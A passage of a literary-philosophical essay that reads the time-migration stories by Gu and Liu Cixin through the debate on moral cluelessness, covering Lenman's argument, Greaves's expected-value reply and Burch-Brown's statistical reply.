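Gu's characters mostly choose for themselves, often at other people's expense. One girl's parents ask whether she wants to go to the future with them, and she says yes, but they leave without her. Another woman wakes, spends lavishly for half a year, then goes back to sleep for thirty years because she is disappointed that the new world is so like the old one. The ambassador, by contrast, complains that the future is too different. Tang Zhu, an entrepreneur in Gu's story, thinks the phrase "time migration" is bad for business because people who move to another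 time, unlike those who move to another country, can't come back. She sells the idea as "time stock" instead, grows rich by insuring the sleepers' property and never goes to sleep herself.

Gu also considers what happens when officials decide who sleeps. Researchers simulate a colony on Saturn's moon Titan in which workers must hibernate whenever the colony doesn't need them. The simulated colonists refuse, and one insists that cryosleep is "a right, not an obligation" and asks how she could know that officials weren't using it to get rid of their opponents. The time migrants have no chance to question the ambassador.

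When sleep is voluntary, fewer than 3% of the simulated colonists choose it, although 60% of the real people they represent had slept before. A simulated psychologist explains that the colonists fear waking up out of touch and alone, and need to build a "homeland in time" together. The time migrants already have something like this, because millions of people from their own age travel with them. This is a decent reason to keep the group together, though the ambassador could still have consulted its members.

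### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) that people can't know most of the effects of what they do. In his best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

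MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break Lenman's argument into steps. Many important acts, and a great many trivial ones, affect who is later born. Those people act and have children of their own, so the effects keep spreading, and the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean". If an act is right because of its actual consequences, then almost nobody can tell whether an act is right. We couldn't even be confident that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we plainly can be confident of that, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

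In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that we can't know which of two acts will actually turn out better, and she doesn't think the unforeseen effects cancel out. If 10,000 effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, the typical imbalance is about √10,000, or 100 effects, which could easily outweigh the one foreseen effect.

She replies that people should choose by expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Helping an old woman across the road might somehow lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either outcome is more likely. These possibilities therefore cancel out in the calculation, even though the actual effects won't, and we should help her because of the good we can foresee.

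Lenman rejects this use of the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the rule gives a probability of one half that it's red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower one if each colour is a separate option. Greaves answers that this shows only that the rule needs limits. It works for a coin toss, and she thinks it clearly works for the two stories about the old woman.

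That reply doesn't help the government in "The Time Migration" much. Greaves thinks a harder problem remains when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent child deaths. Saving the children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that this is good and that it is bad. The time migration is a similar case. Later people might have better technology and a cleaner planet, or the decline might continue and leave them unable to take anyone in. These arguments concern different causes, so they don't cancel out the way the two stories about the old woman do.

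Another reply, Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to follow them. But nobody in the story seems to have tried a time migration before, so the government has no record to learn from.

Lenman's point about births fits the story well. Taking millions of young people out of one generation changes who meets whom and when they have children. By the 120-year stop, nearly everyone alive is probably someone who would not have been born without the programme. The government couldn't have known anything about these people or what they would do.

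Unlike real planners, the migrants can inspect the outcome and leave. A government that buries nuclear waste can't send an official to look at the site in 620 years and then move everyone further into the future if it leaks. The migrants need much less foresight, because they only have to recognise a bad age when they reach it. But even the ambassador sees only the history that happened, and can't compare it with what would have happened if nobody had gone to sleep. And when the migrants settle in the year 11,000 and start having children, they can't inspect the results in advance either.
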